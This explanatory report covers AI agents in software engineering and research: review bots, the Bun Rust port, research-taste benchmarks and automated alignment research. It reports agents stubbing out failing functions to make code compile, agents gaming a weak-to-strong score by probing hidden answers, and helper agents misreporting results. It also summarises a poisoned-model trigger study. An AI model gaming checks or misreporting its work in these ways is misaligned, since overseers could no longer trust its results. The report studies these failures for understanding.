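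This supports the value of a narrower kind of engineering knowledge than most programmers have spent their careers acquiring. Roychoudhury and colleagues think future engineers will need a deep understanding of specifications that a machine can run, and of the field the software serves, such as finance or medicine. They do not expect writing code to be the defining skill, and they do not think engineers will need to be experts in formal methods, the mathematics of proving programs correct. The round-tables were about trustworthy AI for code, so they probably attracted people who already considered verification important. Roychoudhury also helped create one of the tools that participants discussed.

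The participants also worried about cognitive debt, which means gradually losing the understanding of why software works the way it does. A team can use an agent-written program for months without knowing what assumptions are built into it, and only find out when they have to change something. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". A research group might have the same problem when a result looks odd and nobody knows how the code treated missing answers.

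### How far automated review gets

AI could also take over checking code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that, if it had reviewed every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public chatbot, before they reached users. It would have missed the other two thirds, but catching a third is a real improvement because engineers whom Anthropic considers among the world's best at this work had missed all of them.

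The remaining bugs matter more as the volume of code grows. If Claude's code has as many bugs per line as human code, which is one reading of equal quality, an engineer who merges eight times as much code also merges eight times as many bugs. A reviewer that stops a third of them still leaves 5.3 times as many as before, and it would have to stop seven out of eight to keep the number steady. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the extra code is exploratory tooling and cleanup that nobody would have written otherwise, and bugs there may do little harm.

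Human reviewers have much more code to review, but they can't read much faster than they used to. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. An automated reviewer can read all of the code and may improve with each new model. This weakens the case for human engineering knowledge, especially for catching ordinary bugs that a careful reader unfamiliar with the project could find from the code change alone.

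The case is stronger for mistakes like the one in the scoring program. A reviewer who has only the researcher's short instruction must guess how to score a correct answer that follows a compliment, and two copies of the same model may well make the same wrong guess. Better models will guess right more often, and they could ask when they are unsure. For now, it helps to have someone who knows both the study's purpose and how scoring code usually fails.

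### Who gains most from agents

If engineering knowledge helps people direct and check agents, experienced programmers should benefit from agents more than beginners do. But early evidence cast doubt on whether experienced programmers benefit at all. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 real tasks in their own open-source projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to a review by Mali and colleagues. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

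The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to agents in 2026. Their misjudgement is still relevant because Anthropic's research staff were also judging their own productivity when they reported a fourfold gain.

Such trials have since become harder to run. METR (2026) reported selection problems in its follow-up, including in developers' choice of tasks. A developer who dreads doing a task by hand has a reason to leave it out of an experiment that might forbid AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the experiment will understate AI's benefits. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and also plans to use observational data and questionnaires.

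Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used data from Cursor to study a much larger group. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, he compared 24 organisations that already had access to Cursor with 8 that did not. After Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code, the first group merged 39% more changes relative to the second and did not undo significantly more of them. Schulz (2025), writing for Cursor in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, adds that the average size of a change did not differ significantly. That makes it less likely that developers had split the same work into smaller pieces. However, the comparison group of eight organisations was small.

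Sarkar also found that developers with 6.6 more years of experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code about 6% more often. But with autocomplete, less experienced developers accepted more. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan before asking for code, by 1.6 percentage points per 6.6 years of experience. LeadDev quotes Sarkar's suggestion that agents may move production from "the syntactic activity of typing code to the semantic activity" of giving instructions.

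These differences fit the idea that engineering knowledge makes people better at using agents, but they are small, and acceptance is an awkward measure of skill. Experienced developers may accept more because they give better instructions or recognise good code faster. Schulz suggests they may also have better-defined tasks. Designers in Sarkar's data accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and they are unlikely to be better at judging code. They may have had simpler tasks, or accepted whatever seemed to work.

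*AI Agents for Coding in 2025* summarises a study from UC San Diego and Cornell that gives some support to the explanation based on skill. The study observed 13 developers with at least three years' experience and surveyed 99. The developers planned before implementing and checked everything the agents produced. This is hard to reconcile with the round-table participants' impression that developers accept code with limited scrutiny. Habits may have slipped as agents improved, or developers may be more careful when a researcher is watching.

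### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun runs software written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner had written the first version in Zig in a year, without AI. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation covered 535,496 lines of code and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

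Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a Claude model that the company had not yet released, so his account is not independent. But the new version is in use. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

To decide that translating Bun from Zig to Rust was worth doing, Sumner had to know why Bun kept crashing. JavaScript frees unused memory automatically, while in Zig the programmer has to free it. Bun mixes the two, and its code sometimes freed memory twice, too early or not at all. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes. Sumner also had to choose between translating Bun piece by piece and all at once. He had ported part of another program by hand to create Bun, and that experience led him to favour translating everything at once. He kept the structure of the old code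 so that his team would still understand the new version.

He then spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Agents traced how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, and Sumner read over their conclusions. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two automated reviewers examined each change. They were told to assume it was wrong, and they did not see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

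Sumner had to recognise several problems. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another's work by running commands that set aside or discard changes. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they removed the errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He also noticed suspiciously long comments defending workarounds, and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging the new version, he checked that the tests were running and not being skipped, which could have hidden failures.

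Sumner could not have read all the new code. The change added more than a million lines, which would take more than 1,000 hours to read at 1,000 lines an hour, and 11 days contain only 264 hours. He read a lot of the code alongside the original, and otherwise checked that the automated reviewers were catching differences between the two. He also relied heavily on Bun's test suite, which makes about a million separate checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, a language based on JavaScript, so the same tests worked on both versions.

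The new version passed every test but still had 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. One involved a check in the Zig code that also added a file to a list. Rust has a check that looks almost identical, but the compiler leaves it out of the released program, so the file was never added. The version developers use for testing worked normally. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions, and the first Rust release also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version.

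Sumner describes needing to know how memory errors arise, how large translations go wrong, what his tests covered, and what it looks like when an agent takes a shortcut. He describes very little need to write Rust from memory. It is hard to say how much of his knowledge was indispensable, because nobody ran the same port with a less experienced supervisor, and Claude wrote the translation guide, the reviews and the fixes. A less experienced engineer might have needed only a few more days.

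The port was also unusually well suited to agents, because the old program showed what the new one should do in almost every situation and a huge set of tests already existed. Research code rarely has either advantage. The flattery study, for example, has no older scoring program to compare with the new one, so someone has to know what correct scores would look like.

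## Formulating questions and choosing which to pursue

Before anyone writes or checks a scoring program, someone has to decide that flattery is worth studying and what to ask about it. The best-known advice on such decisions is "You and Your Research", a March 1986 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming. Researchers still refer to it when they define research taste, as Kanke (2026) does in *rTaste*. Hamming urged scientists to work on important problems, and he considered a problem important only if they had a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel would have enormous consequences, but he did not count it as important because nobody knew how to begin.

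### What makes a question good

A good research question can be answered with the means available, and its answer would change what someone does or believes. It also still captures the concern that led to it. People often lose that concern without noticing, because they usually make a question answerable by narrowing it, and the narrower question may leave out what first worried them.

A researcher can check whether an answer would change anything by writing down each possible result and what would follow from it. If every result leads to the same action, the experiment can wait. Similarly, in a study of AI agents, Kanke had reviewers say who would act or think differently if a proposed experiment gave a clear answer. The options ranged from nobody to people working on several topics.

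In the flattery study, a first attempt at a question might be "Does chatbot flattery harm people?" This reflects the original concern, and many people would like to know the answer, but it is too vague to answer with a single experiment.

The researcher might ask instead whether the chatbots that flatter most also get the most facts wrong. Testing ten public chatbots would settle that in a day or two. But the ten differ in size and training data, and small models might both flatter more and know less, so a company that read the result still wouldn't know whether reducing flattery would make its own chatbot more accurate.

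The study's actual question, whether flattery training makes a model less accurate on unrelated questions, avoids that problem but leaves out part of the original concern. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan that counts the same revenue twice, and the chatbot calls the plan brilliant. The user may lose money even if the chatbot still answers unrelated questions accurately.

To get closer to that worry, the researcher could ask whether flattery training makes a model less likely to point out a serious mistake in a user's plan. Planting one mistake in each of 500 plans would make this easy to score. But the answer is nearly obvious, because a model trained to praise will probably criticise less. It would be more useful to test whether the model still misses the mistakes when the user explicitly asks for criticism. If it finds them on request, telling users to ask for criticism would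 fix much of the problem. Otherwise, users can't protect themselves and the company has to change the training.

That leaves two decent questions, one about accuracy and one about criticism on request. Studying accuracy might reveal an unexpected side effect, but the criticism question is closer to the harm, and choosing between them takes research taste. Rewriting the questions required no code, though it helped to know that planted mistakes are easy to score.

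### Ideas, forecasts and next steps

AI can be good at tasks that resemble formulating questions, such as generating ideas, without being good at formulating questions. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce particular failures in a model, such as deception, and the agents' best method closed more of the gap to a perfect safety score than ideas from experienced researchers did. But the agents started with a problem that people had chosen and a score that measured their progress.

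Forecasting results is also a separate ability from choosing questions. A researcher who can predict the result of every experiment may still choose poor questions, since researchers usually learn the least from the results that are easiest to predict.

Researchers also have to choose the next experiment once the question is fixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks, using the best attempt by a human expert on each task as the baseline. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power for its experiments counts as having twice the expert's taste. On this measure, the best models' advantage has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 (95% interval: 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also consider picking interesting problems part of research taste, but their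 tasks supply the problem. Anthropic's comparison of next steps likewise starts from projects already under way.

AI therefore seems to be improving quickly at choosing experiments for a given question. It appears to do much worse at choosing the question itself, but those results are much less certain.

### Picking the better of two proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The team kept 45 questions, and the model wrote 80 new proposals for each. Several rounds of mostly automated filtering cut each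 set of 80 to three, leaving 135 proposals.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Four people scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then looked for pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They found 166, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The "correct" answer for each pair is the proposal that this one researcher scored higher.

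To estimate how well other researchers would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from one of the two people who had scored it but had not discussed it with the first researcher. The proposal with the higher score matched the correct answer 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 59% for Kimi K3 and 58% for Grok 4.5. Most of the rest were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including two models that do very well on other tests, Claude Opus 5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%).

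Even the 60% might be luck. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would average 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points, so Fable 5's score is only about 1.9 standard deviations above chance. Fable 5 is also the best of 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Because four proposals appear in ten pairs each, the 92 pairs carry less information than 92 unrelated ones would.

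Some signs suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The researchers' lead is also uncertain. On the 52 pairs without any of the four most frequent proposals, their accuracy falls to about 70%, compared with 62% for Fable 5, and an 8-point gap on so few pairs could easily be chance.

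One of the models' mistakes was to judge proposals on how well they answered the question behind them. They saw the same instructions as the human researchers, which said to judge each proposal on its merits instead. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' reasons were mainly about how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the shared question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Checking whether a proposal answers the question is sensible for an assistant, but it assumes that the question was worth asking.

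Baig and colleagues also had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' choices closely followed their importance ratings, but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated more strongly with those preferences (0.36 to 0.51), yet the models gave novelty almost no weight when choosing. Some of the gap between the models' choices and the researchers' may therefore come from how the models weigh importance and novelty, which further training could plausibly change.

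### What agreement among experts can show

The 77% applies only to pairs where one researcher had a strong and confident preference. Before the discussions, and without filtering by confidence, researchers agreed on just 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Among confident judgments made after discussion, agreement was 68%, and requiring a two-point gap in scores raised it further. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 benchmark pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, which avoided combining scores from different people.

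If every pair had a right answer, we could estimate researchers' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose two researchers each find the right answer independently with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If they agree 77% of the time, *q* is about 0.87, so even a judge who was always right would score only about 87% on this benchmark. If they agree 53% of the time, *q* is about 0.62. On these assumptions, an individual safety researcher's first impression is a weak guide to which proposal is better.

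But the researchers' mistakes are probably not independent. All ten came through two AI safety organisations, the training programme MATS and the research centre Constellation, and one of them supplied about 40% of the correct answers. If people in the same community favour the same topics, they will agree more often without being right more often. Agreement with them is useful evidence that a model could stand in for their feedback, but weaker evidence that it can recognise good research. The benchmark records what the researchers preferred before anyone knew how the projects would turn out, so a model with better taste than theirs could score badly.

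Researchers can resolve only some of their disagreements by talking. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from the discussions. They attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing of earlier work, both of which a conversation can clear up. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and often only the research itself could settle those. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and both may have had good taste.

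Baig and colleagues also describe a small blind trial. In December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other ranked 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. People had picked these two as the best of 40, so their rankings partly reflect human taste.

### Carrying the ideas out

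Ratings of an idea can also change once someone tries it. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the AI-generated ones as more novel than those of human experts. When researchers later carried out ideas from the study, the AI's advantage disappeared, according to Kanke. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously in *IdeaTaste* that it narrowed. Either way, reviewers who only read the proposals had overrated the AI's ideas.

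Kanke therefore had every proposal carried out, including those the AI considered its worst. Six models each received the same seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, along with their code. The papers were so recent that the models had little follow-up work to copy. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments working alone and five more working as a team of copies. It defined what result would count as a pass for each experiment, estimated the probability of that result, and ranked each set of five by how much they were worth pursuing. Another AI agent then had up to 45 minutes on a machine with one GPU to carry out each experiment. One model's provider refused its requests on one paper, so there were 415 experiments instead of 420.

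AI judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. It is easy to be new when the original paper is only a few weeks old, and only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. About 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Many were obvious next steps. Kanke had each model list ten follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched something on those lists. For one paper, the four larger models listed the same check first all eight times, whether they worked alone or in teams.

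The agents were less convincing at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice was the experiment that the auditing models rated most valuable in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The agent's top choice did better by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to +15), and the two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. The top choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

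Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and rank them highly. Their first choices passed the thresholds they had set 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices, which suggests that they partly favored safer experiments. A researcher with good taste would often prefer the riskier one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which proposed most of the less obvious experiments, passed their own thresholds in only 25% of sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. This is partly because the GPT models set stricter thresholds. Still, a laboratory that chose agents by how often their experiments "worked" could end up with the ones that propose more obvious experiments.

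The forecasts show that prediction is a separate ability. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, and always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers scored 0.240, so the agents clearly had some ability to predict outcomes. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five written plans, did about as well, so the agents' own reading and searching had not measurably improved their forecasts.

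All of the judges in Kanke's study were AI models, and there was no human comparison. Two of the three auditing models were also among the six under test. The two models that judged novelty agreed only slightly better than chance. In a test, a majority of the auditors flagged 8 of 10 experiments with a deliberately planted flaw and none of the 10 originals. They were therefore reasonably good at spotting broken work, but the test didn't measure how well they judged value. They rated value after seeing the results and tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, as the agents did. If AI judges share the agents' preference for safe experiments, the 38% may overstate how well the agents choose.

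### Comparing AI with what researchers did next

Published research can be used to measure research taste without anyone rating proposals. Baig and colleagues list TastyBench, an early example from December 2025, among the attempts to measure taste by citation counts or by how fast citations accumulate. Citations are easy to count, but papers also collect them for having famous authors or a fashionable topic, so a model could do well on such a test by recognising what is fashionable.

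Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, then compared the agents' research proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. They collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models. The ideas in the proposals resembled those in the 2026 papers only 18% as much as the papers' ideas resembled one another. The proposals matched the human papers far more often on the problem and the reason for studying it than on the approach and the plan.

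AI proposals that don't match other researchers' work could be original, so Zhong and colleagues had experts compare AI proposals with human papers without telling them which were AI-written. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which makes it less likely that the models had found good directions that everyone else had overlooked.

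The models in this study came closer to human researchers in the problems they named than in the plans for solving them, which complicates the idea that people will choose the questions while AI works out how to answer them. Anthropic's agents did better than researchers at finding methods, but they had a score to improve, which let them discard whatever failed. Without a score, the hard part may be turning a reasonable topic, such as whether chatbot flattery harms people, into a question that some feasible experiment can settle. A language model could easily come up with the topic.

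In *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026), Dani Roytburg and a co-author took four AI safety papers, hid every experiment except those behind the main finding, and asked seven models to propose the missing ones. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models between them recovered all 8 hidden findings from one paper, 10 of 12 from another and 7 of 9 from a third, but only 2 of 7 from the fourth.

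That fourth paper reported that a model trained on a mix of harmless recipes and recipes with poisonous fish behaved well in ordinary tests, but gave harmful answers when a prompt hinted at fish or the sea. The models correctly guessed that the researchers would vary the share of poisonous recipes and try to remove the problem with further safety training. But they missed five findings about inoculation prompting, which tells a model to misbehave while it trains on bad examples so that it won't misbehave without that instruction. The researchers had seen that their result cast doubt on a known safety technique, but none of the seven models made that connection. Even when Roytburg and the co-author revealed one of the five findings, three leading models never proposed two of the others in 35 attempts.

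The missed experiments were not necessarily better than the ones the models proposed. One model suggested giving the altered model to a tester who had not seen the training data, to see whether the tester could discover the fish trigger. This good experiment scored nothing because it wasn't in the paper. The prompt also asked for experiments that would complete the paper's argument, which may have discouraged models from proposing other kinds. The study covered only four papers, and another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the scoring. A commenter also pointed out that the study had wrongly described two models as having memorised one of the papers. The researchers accepted that their check was poor, though both they and the commenter doubted that memorisation had affected the results.

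### When a poor choice is expensive

Good judgment matters more when a bad choice wastes more time and money. In Kanke's study, a single agent could propose and test five experiments for about $15. At $3 each, a laboratory can run all of them instead of deliberating over which to choose, which replaces some research taste with computing power. The fellowship projects in Baig and colleagues' benchmark take one or two people four months, with a computing budget of $15,000 a month. Nobody will run 80 of these to find the best three. Small experiments can help a team choose between such projects, but someone still has to judge whether a small result is good evidence about the larger question.

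Leading laboratories appear to have left research agendas and budget decisions to people in early 2026. According to Kanke, METR's risk assessment of AI agents inside four of them, which covered February and March, found no evidence that any relied on agents for these decisions. Agents might still have chosen well. The laboratories may have been cautious, or they may have had little to gain from delegating, since Owen's interviewees said that forming hypotheses takes relatively little of a project's time. The assessment also predates all six models Kanke tested in October.

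## Designing experiments that can settle a question

An experiment can fail to answer a good question if its results would look much the same whether the answer was yes or no. In the flattery study, the researcher wanted to know whether users can protect themselves by asking for criticism. Suppose a flattering chatbot points out the planted mistake in 60% of business plans, and the researcher suspects adding "Please look for serious mistakes" to the request would raise that to 70%.

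### What a design decides

A good comparison gives the same chatbot either the extra sentence or a neutral one of the same length. Comparing against no added sentence would be weaker, because any extra text might change the replies. The measure could be whether the reply names the planted mistake. Scoring how critical the reply sounds would be easier, but it would reward a chatbot that complains without finding anything. The experiment also needs controls, which rule out other explanations for a good result. Here, the controls are plans without mistakes, because a chatbot that objects to everything would also catch every planted mistake.

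Before running the experiment, the researcher then has to decide how many plans to test and what result would count against the hypothesis. Otherwise, they can easily blame a disappointing result on the wording and carry on, or drop a good idea after a brief run of poor results. They might decide to abandon the hypothesis if 400 plans per version show no clear improvement, or if objections to sound plans rise as much as detections of real mistakes.

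### How a small test misses a real improvement

Suppose the extra sentence raises the true detection rate from 60% to 70%, and the researcher tests each version on *n* different plans. The observed gap will vary from one test to the next, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/*n* + 0.7 × 0.3/*n*). With 40 plans per version, the standard error is 10.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 10-point improvement.

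Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With 40 plans per version, the observed gap has to reach about 21 points to be significant, twice the true improvement. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, is about 16% here.

| Plans per version | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting the improvement | Belief that it works after a null result, starting from 50% |
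|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.6 points | 16% | 47% |
| 100 | 6.7 points | 32% | 42% |
| 200 | 4.7 points | 56% | 32% |
| 400 | 3.4 points | 85% | 14% |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule. A test with 40 plans per version finds nothing 84% of the time if the sentence works and 95% of the time if it doesn't. After such a result, a researcher who began with even odds should put the chance that the sentence works at 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.95), or 47%. That is only slightly below the initial 50%, so the result is very weak evidence for dropping the idea.

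A small test is enough to detect a large effect. If the sentence raised detection from 60% to 90%, a test with 40 plans per version would show the difference about nine times in ten. The researcher therefore needs a rough idea of how big an effect to expect before deciding how much a failure to find one means. Running both versions on the same plans would usually make the effect easier to detect, since some plans are harder than others.

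### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can make such decisions over a whole project. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's original authors grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent therefore can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

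The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, is about how to detect when new data have drifted away from what a model can handle, for models that make predictions from tables of data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits, a computer with full web access, and six days, including a one-day extension. It worked through OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents.

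The authors rejected both papers. The one on personas scored 2 out of 6, and the one on tables scored 1, the lowest possible mark. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its methodological choices "bizarre". Before seeing any results, twelve of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median was 30%.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory, and wrote code to reproduce their results. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The researchers' only technical intervention was to patch a bug in OpenClaw itself. They also extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite.

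### Good hypotheses, rejected early

Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents failed in five ways: they misjudged what a publishable result requires, responded uncreatively to flaws in their designs, did not abandon dead ends, managed time and money poorly, and gradually stopped following instructions.

Both graders found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents gave them up after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, described the reasoning as a "proof by example" fallacy.

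The business-plan example suggests how easily this can happen. Suppose each of six approaches produced a 10-point improvement and was tested once, with 40 cases per version. The chance of missing all six would be 0.84⁶, or about 35%. If only one approach worked, a researcher would discard it 84% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues do not report the power of the agents' tests, so these figures only illustrate the risk. They observed that the agents always started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so early rejection pushed the agents towards their weakest ideas.

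Statistical power only accounts for chance, and larger samples would not have fixed everything. The agent studying personas repeated its negative finding on several models, the largest more than four times the size of the smallest. Africa still objected that the five main traits appeared hand-picked, and testing the same five on more models would not show whether the result holds for other traits. The agent working on tables mostly used artificial shifts in the data, and used real ones only at the end to confirm its findings.

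Both agents had the resources to do better, since they spent less than half of their model credits. The one studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Some basic positive results had led it to ignore two other methods it had planned to try. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again. Both agents also went over the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to get their papers rejected without review.

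That reviewer was another AI agent that saw only the finished PDF. It often spotted the same problems as the human graders. On the paper about tables, it wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". But the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and never restarted with a better design. This could mean AI is better at recognising a weak experiment than at repairing one. Kirgis and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether this is so, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

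The agents had some good research habits. When a replication seemed to reverse one finding, an agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues saw no evidence that the agents had faked results to tell a better story. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The graders also found a few minor results interesting, such as evidence that training a model only on the style of misbehaviour does not make it misbehave more broadly.

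### A second model and some doubts about the test

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex, because OpenClaw might have held Opus 4.8 back. The new agent did better in that it found a dataset with a real shift, but it spent most of its credits moving between hypotheses before it began to scale up a promising one. It ran out of credits after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and its experiments were again too small. Neither agent had reserved enough resources for a convincing test, although Opus 4.8 had underspent and GPT-5.6 Sol had overspent.

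The evidence is still thin, covering two questions and five runs, including two pilots in which Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged the negative papers. They also had six days, while the original authors had months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents left resources unused and the graders complained mainly about the choice of experiments.

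The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the design and interpretation. The paper diagnoses a lack of creative problem solving, but some of the team's co-authors instead see faulty reasoning or an agent locked into its first conclusion.

Stronger models may do better. The pilots without extended reasoning produced worse papers, so thinking for longer helped. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They could not use Fable 5 as the researcher in this study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. They did ask it to improve the agents' instructions after the pilots, but it made broad changes based on a single example, much the same mistake the agents had made.

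### When agents have a score to improve

Agents have done far better on research problems with a numerical score. One such problem is how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) studies a small version, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's often incorrect labels. The goal is for the strong model to do as well as it would with correct labels.

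The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, and a new method gets it to 75%, that method has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 75% of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

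The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings. But the human comparison was modest, since two people spent a week tuning existing methods while the agents spent 800 hours searching for new ones. People also chose the problem and how to score the results, and gave each agent a different starting direction. Without those directions, the agents converged on a few ideas and progressed more slowly.

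The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On math questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak model. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden answers. The researchers had tried to remove such shortcuts from the data, for example by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, but they had not predicted these. They ended up running the main search on a dataset of chat preferences, which was harder to exploit.

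The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect they implemented it badly. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the data and models used to find them.

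### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied a similar approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

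People designed the experiment to be hard to exploit. Agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests for each behaviour, while another test stayed hidden from them. They submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. The final score was the geometric mean of progress on each test. If a method closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 40% but the geometric mean would be zero, so agents had to make progress on every test. They also had to write up each method before seeing its results, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. The agents' top methods beat the original model on the hidden test for all ten behaviours.

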